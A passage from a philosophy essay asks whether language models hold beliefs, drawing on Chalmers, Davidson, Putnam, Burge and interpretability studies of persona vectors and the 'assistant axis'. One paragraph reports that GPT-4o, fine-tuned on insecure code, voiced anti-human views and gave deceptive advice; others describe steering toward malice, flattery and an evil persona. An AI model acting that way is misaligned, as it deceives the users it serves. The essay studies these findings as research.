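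*Where is the Mind?* replies to Birch by describing how the network uses earlier text. As the network processes each token, software caches some of the resulting numbers, and attention retrieves them at later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", a pattern for "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to that word.

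However, these connections add less to the transcript than one might expect from the numbers. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the cache by running the same weights over the transcript, which gives almost exactly the same values. The weights and the transcript together therefore fix the cache's contents. This helps a defender of supervenience, since the move leaves the supervenience base intact. Birch could still say that the rebuilt state is a copy of the earlier one and not its continuation, and the similarity between the two states won't settle that question.

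A different model cannot use the old cache, so it has to process the transcript with its own weights and might pick another rhyme. *Where is the Mind?* concludes that a conversation that changes models has two minds in succession, and so prefers virtual instances to threads.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, imagines two models taking turns writing a text, one token at a time. He expects the text to remain coherent, though he has not tried it, and suggests that threads exist only at the level of single tokens, if at all. The case also poses a difficulty for virtual instances, because two models would have written a single sentence. Congdon also points to models that send different tokens through different sub-networks, known as experts. This example is weaker because all tokens still pass through the same attention layers, as *Where is the Mind?* notes.

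### Quasi-belief

Chalmers doesn't claim that threads have beliefs. He says that they have quasi-beliefs:

A system quasi-believes that p if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes that p.

Interpretivists offer this condition as an account of belief itself. Chalmers uses it only to define a new word, "quasi-belief", so people who disagree about belief can all use the word. For example, a programmer can ask whether a coding agent quasi-believes it is writing for Linux or Windows, and use the answer to predict which library it will call.

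In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape, so the notion leaves open whether a system has any mental states. It also doesn't pick out one bearer, since a conversation and a character within it might both be interpretable. Finally, quasi-beliefs depend on an appropriate scheme of interpretation, and the notion doesn't determine which scheme is appropriate. The answer about cholera could show a quasi-belief that bad air causes the disease or one about what a doctor would have said in 1850, depending on the scheme.

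Congdon objects that telling a model to play a villain reverses its quasi-beliefs at once. He thinks quasi-beliefs that change this easily are predictions tied to their context, not psychological states. Chalmers replies to objections of this kind that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, which he thinks current models have. The instruction may also change less than Congdon assumes. A person who agrees to play a villain says different things without changing her mind, and a model might do the same.

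### Role play

Murray Shanahan and two colleagues divide up the system differently in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They call the language model, with its sampling procedure and user interface, a simulator, and the characters it generates simulacra. On this view, talk of beliefs describes a character. The helpful assistant is a character too, so its answer that a bacterium causes cholera is no more the simulator's own opinion than the doctor's answer is. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) takes a related approach and treats conversation with chatbots as make-believe.

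In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that he wanted to remind readers how differently these systems work from people. He does not claim that no such system could ever have beliefs. He is wary of saying that a simple chatbot has a belief about whether a pot is full of water, because it cannot check. There is less reason for caution with a system that can see, use tools or act. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) extends this to goals and intentions, and suggests that a longer life and a lasting memory might justify talk of desires. By this standard, a coding agent that can list a folder's contents has a better claim to a belief about the folder than a chatbot has to one about the pot.

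Critics of the role-play view start with its treatment of characters. Birch compares a chatbot's character with Frodo Baggins, but *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* points out that Frodo cannot answer his readers, while a chatbot responds to its user. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters and argues that the view that they are illusory rests on a category error. Its minimal claim is that we can make sense of characters as having minds, and that it may be useful to treat them as having beliefs that continue through a conversation. An opponent of realism could accept this claim, because it requires little more than quasi-belief.

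Another difficulty is whether whatever plays the role has beliefs of its own. An actor playing Hamlet believes that he is on a stage and that the sword is blunt, and these beliefs help explain how he performs. If nothing in a chatbot believes anything, "role play" describes it only loosely. But if some part of the system keeps track of the truth while the doctor it plays talks about bad air, the system arguably has beliefs itself.

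*Where is the Mind?* describes 2026 work by Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that models could play historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. This favours describing the doctor as a part the system plays. However, other kinds of training changed both the models' truth representations and their later reasoning.

### Character traits in activations

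The activations at one layer of a network form a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A character trait may correspond to a direction in that space. In Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors, Runjin Chen's team looked for such directions by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to display a trait with its activations when it was prompted to suppress it. *Where is the Mind?* reports that the team found seven in two small open models, including ones for malice, flattery and making things up. Adding to the activations along a direction brings out the trait, and subtracting suppresses it.

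Training can push a model along these directions unintentionally. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It began to express anti-human views and give deceptive advice on unrelated subjects, while models fine-tuned on secure code did not. Such narrow training could hardly have taught the model a whole set of malicious opinions, so *Where is the Mind?* infers that the weights already contained what was needed to produce them.

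These directions don't capture everything about a character. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that models steered towards malice or flattery displayed the trait, but their tendency to persuade people did not consistently change. Training a model on malicious examples did change that tendency.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters more broadly by asking three open models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. For each role, they averaged a model's activations over its answers to 240 questions. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main dimension ran from roles resembling the usual helpful assistant to fantastical ones. When the researchers told the model Qwen to act as a debugger, it still gave its name as Qwen. After they steered it away from the assistant end of that dimension,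 it gave its name as Alex Carter and described itself as a developer with over a decade of experience.

Models also drifted along this axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the assistant character in coding conversations but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. The latest user message predicted much of the model's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but little of the change since the previous turn (R² of 0.10). So the character a model speaks as in a given run depends heavily on context, even though the weights make the assistant the default.

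A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* changed the character without changing the weights or the text. It used a conversation in which Qwen had come to speak as a character that described itself as conscious, which Chalmers calls Aura. The experiment shifted the cached values for Qwen's own earlier words by about 15% towards the assistant. When asked who it was, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit, and a language model all ten times with it. On twelve other questions, the edit lowered the average score for Aura-like answers from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9. If these answers express beliefs, then two runs with the same weights and transcript can differ in what they believe. The weights and transcript normally determine those beliefs only because they also determine the activations, which the edit changed.

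Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked whether each character has its own mechanism for preferences. They trained probes on the activations of two models to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. A probe trained on activations from the assistant also predicted and steered the choices of other characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. This is evidence that at least some of the mechanism belongs to the model as a whole, although what it ranks highly depends on the character. The result doesn't rule out that the assistant's preferences persist elsewhere in the network while the evil character is speaking.

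### Could a character be the believer?

*Where is the Mind?* uses results like these to add two candidates to the list. The first is the part of a run during which one character is active. A conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura would then contain two believers, each with a more coherent set of beliefs than the run as a whole. Their beliefs would depend on the same kinds of fact as those of a virtual instance, but two conversations could share trained beliefs only where their characters agreed. One objection is that Aura would come into existence already remembering what the assistant had been told, which makes the two seem more like one believer whose character has changed. Most people took that view of Phineas Gage, whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his head. They concluded that he was still the same person.

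The second candidate is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given character, wherever it appears. On this view, a user who loses an account and coaxes Aura back in a new conversation is talking to the same individual as before. This requires characters to have natural boundaries rather than blend into one another. The evidence for such boundaries is incomplete. It is strongest for the assistant, and there are signs of them for the evil character and Aura.

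On this view, two conversations share a believer whenever the same character is active in both. The model speaks as the assistant in both the success run and the failure run, so one believer would hold both that the report is gone and that it is still in the folder. *Where is the Mind?* suggests treating simultaneous conversations as branches of one mind, whose beliefs can conflict, as a person's beliefs at different times can. But then the attribution has to specify the branch, and what the assistant believes about the report on that branch still depends on that conversation's context and activations.

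## Do training history and surroundings matter too?

Two customers might each ask a coding agent to delete a file named "report". If their folders look the same, the two runs can have the same weights, context and random seed. They then perform the same computation, and both answer that the report is gone. If these answers express beliefs, the beliefs are about different files. The difference depends on which folder each run can access, not on anything inside the run.

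Externalists hold that such a difference in surroundings can change what a belief is about. An internalist can answer that both runs have the same belief, that "the report in this folder" is gone. That answer is harder to give for general concepts such as water, arthritis and dogs, which the best-known arguments for externalism concern.

### Alike inside, different in content

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that matches ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before either planet has chemistry, nobody can tell the two liquids apart. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain why "water" still refers to different things on the two planets. We can truly say that Twin Earth contains no water, only something that looks and tastes like it. When chemists discovered that water is H₂O, they learned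 what the word had always referred to rather than giving it a new meaning.

Putnam's example about words also applies to beliefs. A woman on Earth who sincerely says "Water is wet" believes something about H₂O, and her twin believes something about XYZ. The two women are not exact duplicates, because human bodies consist largely of water. This complication does not arise for language models, because if writers on both planets had produced the same text, companies on both could train networks with exactly the same weights.

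In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that what a person believes depends partly on their community. In his example, a man with arthritis in his wrists tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for pains like the one in his thigh. There, what he tells his doctor is true. But nobody in that community has our concept of arthritis, so he has no beliefs about arthritis, although nothing inside him is different.

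One objection is that the first man only misused a word, like the companion who might use "yawl" for a ketch. Davidson was not persuaded by Burge's argument, because he did not think a speaker's words must mean what the experts in his community mean by them. Burge can reply that the man, once corrected, stops worrying that he has arthritis in his thigh and does not say he had been talking about something else.

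Davidson's own example concerns history. In 1987 he imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and appears to speak English. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts, because he has never met these friends and so cannot recognise them, and has never learned what any word means.

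Davidson's "Representation and Interpretation" (1990) argues that "Thoughts require a history" and that nobody can have a thought about stars, squid or sawdust unless the thought somehow traces back to samples of them. This requirement is the obstacle to Swampman's having thoughts, rather than his strange origin or his material. Davidson would still credit a friend with thoughts if the friend turned out to contain silicon chips.

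It is hard to deny that Swampman lacks memories of Davidson's friends, since remembering someone requires having met or known of them. The claim that he has no thoughts at all is much more controversial. He might, for instance, believe that something is in front of him, even if he cannot yet have beliefs about dogs.

The example also clarifies what Davidson meant by supervenience. He and Swampman are alike down to the last molecule but differ mentally. This fits his 1970 formula only if its "physical respects" include facts about what caused a state, such as having seen a dog last week, which is true of Davidson but not of Swampman.

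### A weights file produced by chance

A language model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, is a string of about 1.1 trillion zeros and ones. A machine that tossed a coin for each bit could produce the same string that a company got by training a model on human text. The odds are about one in 10 to the power of 337 billion, so this will never happen, but it is possible in the sense that Swampman is. The trained file and the chance file would then define the same function f from contexts to probabilities, and both would output "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

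When a developer downloads a trained model, the copy has its weights because the original has them. The copy therefore inherits the original's training history and, through it, a causal connection to what people have written. A file that had the same weights by chance would lack that connection.

Causal theories of content hold that a state is about the thing that stands in the right causal relation to it. The trained file's answer, "Paris", depends on the city through the text people wrote about it. If France had moved its capital to Lyon a century ago, that text would have been different, and so would the answer. The chance file would still have answered "Paris", so on a causal theory its answer is not about Paris.

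Under a causal theory, the answer can differ for different parts of a conversation. If a user writes that her cat Biscuit is ill, the name enters both computations through her message, which has a causal history even when the weights have none. Whatever connects the trained model's later uses of "Biscuit" to the cat therefore also connects the chance file's uses to it.

Teleological theories add that a state's content depends on its function, which comes from a history of selection. When a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, it has mistaken the dirt for a fly, because the mechanism it uses evolved to catch flies. Nothing selected the weights in the chance file, so they have no functions, and on these theories its states represent nothing.

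The answer is less clear for the trained file, because it depends on what training selects for. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) describes the dispute. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting the next token concerns relations between words and gives a model no function directed at the world, though he has since modified his position. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière replied that later training can provide such a function, for example when people rate a model's answers for truth. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively small part of training would make this difference, since models produced impressive text without it.

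This objection is weak because the chance file produces equally impressive text, so anyone who accepts a teleological theory already denies that the quality of the text settles the matter. If developers reward a coding agent when its commands have the right effect on a folder, they select for something outside the text, even if only briefly.

Internalist theories imply that the two files have the same content. According to conceptual role theories, for instance, the meaning of a word depends on how the corresponding concept functions in reasoning and action. Both files assign the same probability to "Biscuit is an animal" after "Biscuit is a cat", so if one has the concept of a cat, the other does too.

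### Davidson's conditions for a thinking machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson's "Turing's Test" (1990) simplifies this by having the interrogator face a single object and decide whether it thinks.

Davidson accepts that sensible answers in English cannot be an accident and must depend on knowledge of English and of the world, but that knowledge may be the programmer's. The programmer could have connected the words with things herself and given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The interrogator cannot rule this out from typed messages. Davidson objects that the interrogator sees too little of what lies outside the machine, in particular how its answers depend on things the interrogator can also observe. He does not recommend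 looking inside the machine.

His essay implies four conditions:

- The machine produces its answers itself, without a hidden person typing them.
- Its words respond to objects and events that an interpreter can also observe.
- It acquired these responses through past dealings with things of the same sort.
- A human interpreter could understand it, which requires some physical resemblance to a person, at least in what it can perceive and do.

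The third condition excludes a computer with a camera and a ready-made program that prints "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into range. Davidson adapts Putnam's argument and imagines a man who has only met "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs. This man means cog by "dog", so he is mistaken when he applies the word to a dog. The computer has met neither dogs nor cogs, and Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything.

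A response has many causes, and even a long history with dogs leaves it unclear which of them the response is about. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, gives the example of somebody watching television. Her response has causes in her eyes, the light in front of the screen, the television set, the cable outside and distant events going back to the Big Bang. Davidson's solution was triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses to it. Their thoughts are about the point where the two causal chains meet.

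Davidson also used triangulation to explain the concept of error, which he held that belief requires. The concept has a use when two people interpret each other and disagree. Two lions hunting the same gazelle also respond to it and to each other, but this primitive triangulation does not give them a distinction between true and false belief.

Ludwig doubts that a second person is necessary for either purpose. When two people watch television on a sofa, the nearest common cause of their responses is the light in front of the screen, which is not what they are thinking about. A person alone can compare her own responses by looking at a table, turning away and looking again. She can also discover a mistake when a calculation leads to trouble. Ludwig also questions the assumption that something independently specifiable determines what a thought is about. Davidson's reason was that language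 is public, so any speaker must be open to interpretation, which is the premise Ellis found unsupported.

### Which kinds of contact count?

A model trained only on text seems to be in the position of Davidson's first machine, which has connections only between words. Defenders of the model can reply that these connections come from millions of people who dealt with the world, and that Davidson asks only that a thought "somehow" trace back to samples. Everyone's thoughts about Aristotle, for example, reach him through texts. But as Grindrod notes in discussing Coelho Mollo and Millière, people also have direct contact with many other things, while a text-only model has none. Davidson also wanted a thinking machine to have learned from its own dealings with the world, and text-only training falls short of that for dogs and cities. It comes closer for text itself, since a user and a model revising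 a poem together can both respond to the same missing rhyme.

Image input strengthens the connection. A model trained on captioned photographs of dogs differs from Davidson's computer, because dogs helped to cause its present responses. The captions also record how other people responded to the same scenes. But the people who wrote the captions never responded to the model, so this training lacks one side of the triangle. A later conversation about a photograph can supply that side, because the user may point out that the animal is a wolf and the model can process the picture again.

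The best case that some models meet Davidson's conditions is a coding agent that shares a folder with its user. The agent says the report is gone, and the user replies that she can still see it. The agent lists the folder, finds the file, and explains that its first command failed. Both respond to the same file and to each other, and the agent's actions change the file they are discussing. *AI in society* (2022), which applies triangulation to teams of people and machines, treats this convergence as a matter of degree. Davidson likewise thought it made most sense to treat thoughtfulness as coming in degrees, as it does in a growing child.

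A critic can accept everything in this description except that the agent has the concept of error. Perhaps the agent has only learned that an apology and a second command usually follow a complaint, in which case it and the user resemble the two lions. The arrangement of agent, user and file cannot settle this, because on the reading of Davidson that Ludwig discusses, creatures fully triangulate only if they have the concept of error. An interpreter would have to see whether the agent distinguishes between kinds of mistake. For example, the agent might check the time of a listing to find out whether its claim was wrong when it made it or became wrong because somebody restored the file afterwards.

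Even if the agent passes, it passes only for files. Its triangulation with the user contributes nothing to its concept of a squid, which still depends on what it learned in training.

### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Some philosophers ask whether the words in a model's output have meaning, leaving aside whether the model has thoughts. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They also imagine a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence to someone after reading it in a short, unreliable article. The ants' tracks are not about anyone, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so his beliefs cannot explain why the name in his message refers to Peano. It refers to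 Peano because of the name's history in the community from which Luke learned it.

A model trained on the same article might be in Luke's position. The usual objection is that models receive only the forms of words, which alone don't determine what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these forms have histories, and that a word's history can connect it to the world whether or not its user knows that history. They think whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community, and they don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer.

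They also describe a man, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. If he writes about Peano, he seems to succeed in referring to him. This is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and nobody doubts that he can intend something by his words.

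In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that reference requires intentions and that models do not have them. If Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", she has said something false, even if everyone else thinks she means the cricket bat. Her intention seems to fix what "bat" means. Borrowing a name also requires an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke observed that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer using it for the emperor.

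Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but think an implicit intention to use words as one's community does would be enough, since children refer to things without thinking about reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit, but deny that models have even an implicit one. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket. Grindrod explains that this is true only until attention brings in the surrounding words, after which later layers can treat the two kinds of bat differently. This removes one reason for thinking that a model can't intend anything, though it doesn't show that a model does.

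Grindrod argues that a word in a model's output can have meaning without any intention behind it. He adapts Evans's distinction between the producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers, such as Aristotle's friends, know the person and add to what the community associates with the name. Consumers draw on that information, as everyone alive now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks models are only consumers, but that consumers still use names in the full sense.

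Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he needs another way to settle which bat an ambiguous sentence is about. He mentions the proposal that later events, such as the rest of the conversation, can determine what a word referred to. In that case, the meaning of an output would depend on facts about the future as well as the past.

He finds further support in the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On her account, people keep reproducing a word because it is useful to speakers and hearers, and a new use has meaning if it descends from those earlier uses. The ants' tracks do not descend from them, but a model's output arguably does, since the model repeats words in the places where they have been useful.

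Hattiangadi and Schoubye end with a case that resembles Twin Earth. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, whose texts have the same statistics as English texts. A model trained on these texts would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond only to statistical patterns and not to whether text is intelligible. An externalist can accept the case and draw a different conclusion. In Twin Earth, twins with the same internal states use "water" for different liquids, but the word has a meaning on both planets. The English* case likewise shows that the weights alone do not fix what the words mean, which leaves open whether they mean anything.

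### From words to beliefs

The word "Paris" in a model's output could refer to Paris without the model believing anything about Paris, just as a photocopier can produce meaningful words without having beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything.

To infer a belief from the words, we must also assume that the system has a state that works as a belief, and that the history that gives the word its reference also gives this state its content. In Burge's example, the patient obviously has beliefs and only their content is in doubt. For a model, both assumptions need support.

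Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models' outputs are meaningless partly from the premise that models lack the relevant beliefs and intentions. Using that conclusion as evidence that models have no beliefs would therefore be circular.

### What the computation still fixes

Earlier, g was the function from all the relevant facts F to a subject's attitudes. F can be divided into the narrow facts N, about the running computation, and the wide facts W, about history and surroundings:

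attitudes = g(N, W)

In each example, N is the same for both subjects but W differs. If externalists are right that the attitudes differ too, N alone does not fix them, and neither do the weights, which are only part of N. The examples don't challenge supervenience on N and W together, because none has two subjects alike in both. Twin Earth has a different liquid, Burge's second community has different habits of speech, and the chance file has a different past. These differences are all physical, or at least depend on physical ones.

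How much the computation fixes depends on which argument one accepts. In Putnam's and Burge's thought experiments, the subjects all have beliefs, and only what those beliefs are about varies with their history and surroundings. The computation could therefore still settle whether a system has beliefs or desires at all. On Davidson's view, a system with the wrong history has no thoughts, so the computation would not settle even whether a system has beliefs.

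Internalists reply that something in the content is the same on both planets. Jerry Fodor once proposed that this narrow content is a rule that leads from a subject's surroundings to what her belief is about there. In the notation above, holding N fixed turns g into a function of W alone:

n(W) = g(N, W)

The woman who says "Water is wet" and her twin have the same n, which gives a belief about H₂O on Earth and a belief about XYZ on Twin Earth. Similarly, two people who say "I am hungry" follow the same rule for using "I", but each says something about a different person. The two coding agents also share a rule, under which the folder each run can access determines which file its belief is about.

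Narrow content is attractive because it explains why duplicates behave alike. Both agents send the same command next, and both would react the same way to an error message. Someone who only wants to predict the next output can ignore whether the weights came from training or from coin tosses. An externalist can answer that we usually want to explain more than the output. The same command deletes one customer's file in the first run and another's in the second, and to explain why a particular file is gone, we have to say which folder the agent was working on.

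Narrow content is also less informative than the content we ordinarily attribute. "The report is gone" is true or false, but the rule n is neither until W is filled in. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a related difficulty for conceptual role theories. Even if a model follows the rules that logic books give for "and", that does not by itself make "and" in its output mean *and*, because a simple electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false.

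An internalist can answer that a model's words stand in far more relations than the two or three that define "and", so few other things share the whole pattern. This narrows the possible interpretations but leaves more than one. The scheme on which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome preserves every relation between sentences, so the internal pattern fits both it and the ordinary scheme equally well. To exclude it, an internalist would have to appeal to something besides the pattern, such as Lewis's idea that some contents are more natural than others.

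## Is behaviour enough, or does the inner computation matter?

Putnam's twins are the same inside but have different surroundings. We can instead keep the surroundings and outputs the same and vary the computation. Suppose two programs compute the same function f by different methods, so they assign the same next-token probabilities in every possible context. Do they have the same beliefs?

Interpretivists must say that the two programs have the same attitudes if the correct interpretation depends only on a system's behaviour and environment. Representationalists identify beliefs with inner states, so they need to know how each program works before they can say whether the attitudes are the same.

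### A machine that looks everything up

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every conversation of that length in which one party always replies sensibly. Whenever the other person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, since the programmers did all the thinking.

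In principle, a table could replace a language model in the same way. Yetman notes in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that a table of inputs and outputs can realise any finite function, and f is finite if the context has a maximum length. Nobody could build the table, because it would need a row for each of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

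Some critics think that real models work like much smaller tables, which store patterns from the training text and reproduce them. This is easier to test, because a small table has gaps. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain 13 × 12. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name codes from a different part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random. The model scored 36% when they rotated the whole colour space, which gave each code a new name but preserved the distances between colours, even though the training text is unlikely to have contained these pairs.

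Yetman concludes that the model in this experiment was not just looking up answers, but denies that flexible behaviour alone proves a system has representations. A driver who finds her way to a school by an unfamiliar route may have a map in her head, or she may have tried every road or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn". Block's kind of table has an answer for every input, so no test of its outputs could distinguish it from the network it replaced.

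### A body controlled from Mars

Block's machine only exchanges text. In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a case that includes perception and movement. A body that looks human has, in place of a brain, a radio link to a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast number of rules stating what a typical human with a given past would do in response to a given stimulation. The body dodges cars, asks for directions and complains about the rain, as a person would. Peacocke thought it nevertheless had no beliefs or desires.

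Suppose a Martian operator controls the body instead. In this case there are beliefs, but they belong to the operator. The body may back away from a dog and say "I'm frightened", while the operator, safe on Mars, wants to see how the dog's owner reacts. The interpretation that best fits the body's behaviour attributes fear to a person who doesn't exist.

### Who would credit these machines with beliefs?

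Davidson can deny beliefs to both machines without a theory of how minds compute. His conditions for a thinking machine exclude a body with an operator because it does not produce its own answers. They also exclude both tables because their responses come from programmers rather than from past interactions with things.

However, engineers could give a lookup table a history. Suppose a coding agent meets all of Davidson's conditions, and engineers list its every response in a table, then replace the agent with the table. The table's responses to files trace back to the agent's interactions with files, much as a downloaded copy of a model inherits the original's training history. Davidson's conditions give no clear reason to deny that this table has beliefs.

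DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* quotes Dennett's description of the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. This method works as well on Block's lookup table as on aunt Bertha. Dennett's usual reply to such examples was that they are physically impossible. A real system that performed as well, at a manageable size and speed, would have to generate its answers through some efficient inner organisation, so good behaviour is excellent evidence of the right kind of inner organisation. This is convincing as a point about evidence. But if belief consists in being predictable in this way, the impossible table would have beliefs too, and Dennett's reply does not explain why that would be acceptable.

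Representationalists have a more direct answer. In Yetman's account, a state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Many different contexts could include a folder listing that shows a report is gone. In a network, the same pattern of activation might occur in all of them and help produce the output. The table has a separate row for each context, and no row plays any part in the response to another context, so the table has no state that it uses whenever the report is gone.

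An interpretivist could compromise by requiring the right behaviour and excluding certain causes of it, such as an operator or a complete lookup table. This would give the verdicts Block and Peacocke wanted. But attitudes would then depend partly on what goes on inside the system, and the interpretivist would have to explain why these causes disqualify a system and others do not.

### Three versions of the interpreter's task

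Chalmers distinguishes three versions of radical interpretation by the evidence they allow. Let B be a system's responses to all possible inputs, C its computation, P all the physical facts about it, and W its history and surroundings.

| Version | What the interpreter may use | What fixes the attitudes if this evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural (Davidson) | What the system does, and in what circumstances | attitudes = g(B, W) |
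| Physical (Lewis) | Everything about the system as a physical thing | attitudes = g(P), or g(P, W) if externalists are right |
| Computational (Chalmers) | The algorithm, its states and the relevant surroundings | attitudes = g(C, W) |

An interpreter may use evidence even if attitudes don't supervene on it. But if the complete evidence always determines the right answer, attitudes do supervene on it, because two systems that match in that evidence must then have the same attitudes.

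The behavioural version is the strongest, since it implies that a network and a table with the same B and W cannot differ in any belief. Chalmers describes Davidson's interpreter as restricted to behaviour. This is true of the evidence she collects, but Davidson later required thoughts to have a history, so his view also depends heavily on W. In 1970 he claimed only that the mental supervenes on the physical. To show that it supervenes on B and W alone, he needs his further premise that an interpreter could in principle learn everything there is to know about a subject's attitudes.

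Lewis's interpreter starts from the physical facts about Karl and has to "solve for the rest". She should say how strongly Karl believes or desires each thing at each time, and state the contents in both Karl's language and ours. She can open Karl's head, so she would notice a radio receiver or a lookup table. The physical version therefore allows Karl and a lookup table with the same behaviour to have different attitudes, but whether they do depends on Lewis's constraints on a good interpretation and on whether the inner differences affect how well an interpretation meets them.

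Chalmers's version, g(C, W), allows more differences than g(B, W) and fewer than g(P, W), because the physical facts determine the computation and the computation determines what a system would do. On this version, the network and the table can differ in their beliefs, but two machines that run the same network in the same surroundings must have the same beliefs, even if their chips differ. Chalmers thinks his version is closer to a practical task than Lewis's, because developers know far more about a network than anyone knows about Karl's brain.

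The computational version needs a standard for when two computations count as the same. If adding the same numbers in a different order counts as a different computation, almost any rewriting of the software could in principle change what a model believes. If only the final output counts, the computational version becomes the behavioural one. The interesting claims use a standard between these two. For example, one might hold that two programs share a belief about the report only if both compute whether the report is in the folder and use the result for the same purposes.

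### What a model would need inside

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs and desires require both inner representations and stable dispositions to act. They ask whether language models meet a condition from each of five approaches to representation, without choosing a single theory.

- **Information.** A representation has to carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Probes can read many facts about the input from a model's activations.
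- **Causal power.** The representation has to affect what the system does. When researchers edit some of these activations, the outputs change in the expected way.
- **Ordinary reasoning.** Representations have to interact roughly as beliefs do in everyday psychology. When GPT-4 judged whether a makeshift object was a mop, for instance, its shape and the way somebody used it mattered more than the purpose for which it was made, as they do for people.
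- **Structure.** Relations among the representations have to mirror relations among the things they represent. After seeing examples of only north and east on a grid of numbers, GPT-3 could also identify south and west.
- **Selection.** A process of selection has to give the representation its function. Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce errors. These changes are not random, as mutations are, but Goldstein and Levinstein think both processes give a clear sense of what a state is for.

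The evidence on ordinary reasoning is the most mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein mention models that learn "A is B" but fail to infer "B is A", and others that solve a well-known logic puzzle but not simple variants of it. Newer models may do better, but such failures show that an inner state can carry the right information without supporting all the inferences we would expect of a belief. They also accept that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the conditions to a small degree, but think the case for language models is much stronger because language models meet the conditions more fully.

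Nothing in the five conditions distinguishes believing something from wanting it. For that, Goldstein and Levinstein turn to action, where they are less confident.

### Does a model act on stable goals?

On the interpretivist approach, a system has beliefs and desires only if its actions make sense as ways of promoting its goals. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires, in reply to the worry that a chatbot's text is too little to count as action. They also cite results from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. One version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had previously played the responder, while a later version did not change its offer. They find such results suggestive but not decisive.

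Coding agents provide better evidence, because they divide a task into steps, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein raise three doubts about them. An agent's goals come from the user's instructions, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from training and instructions rather than a coherent set of desires.

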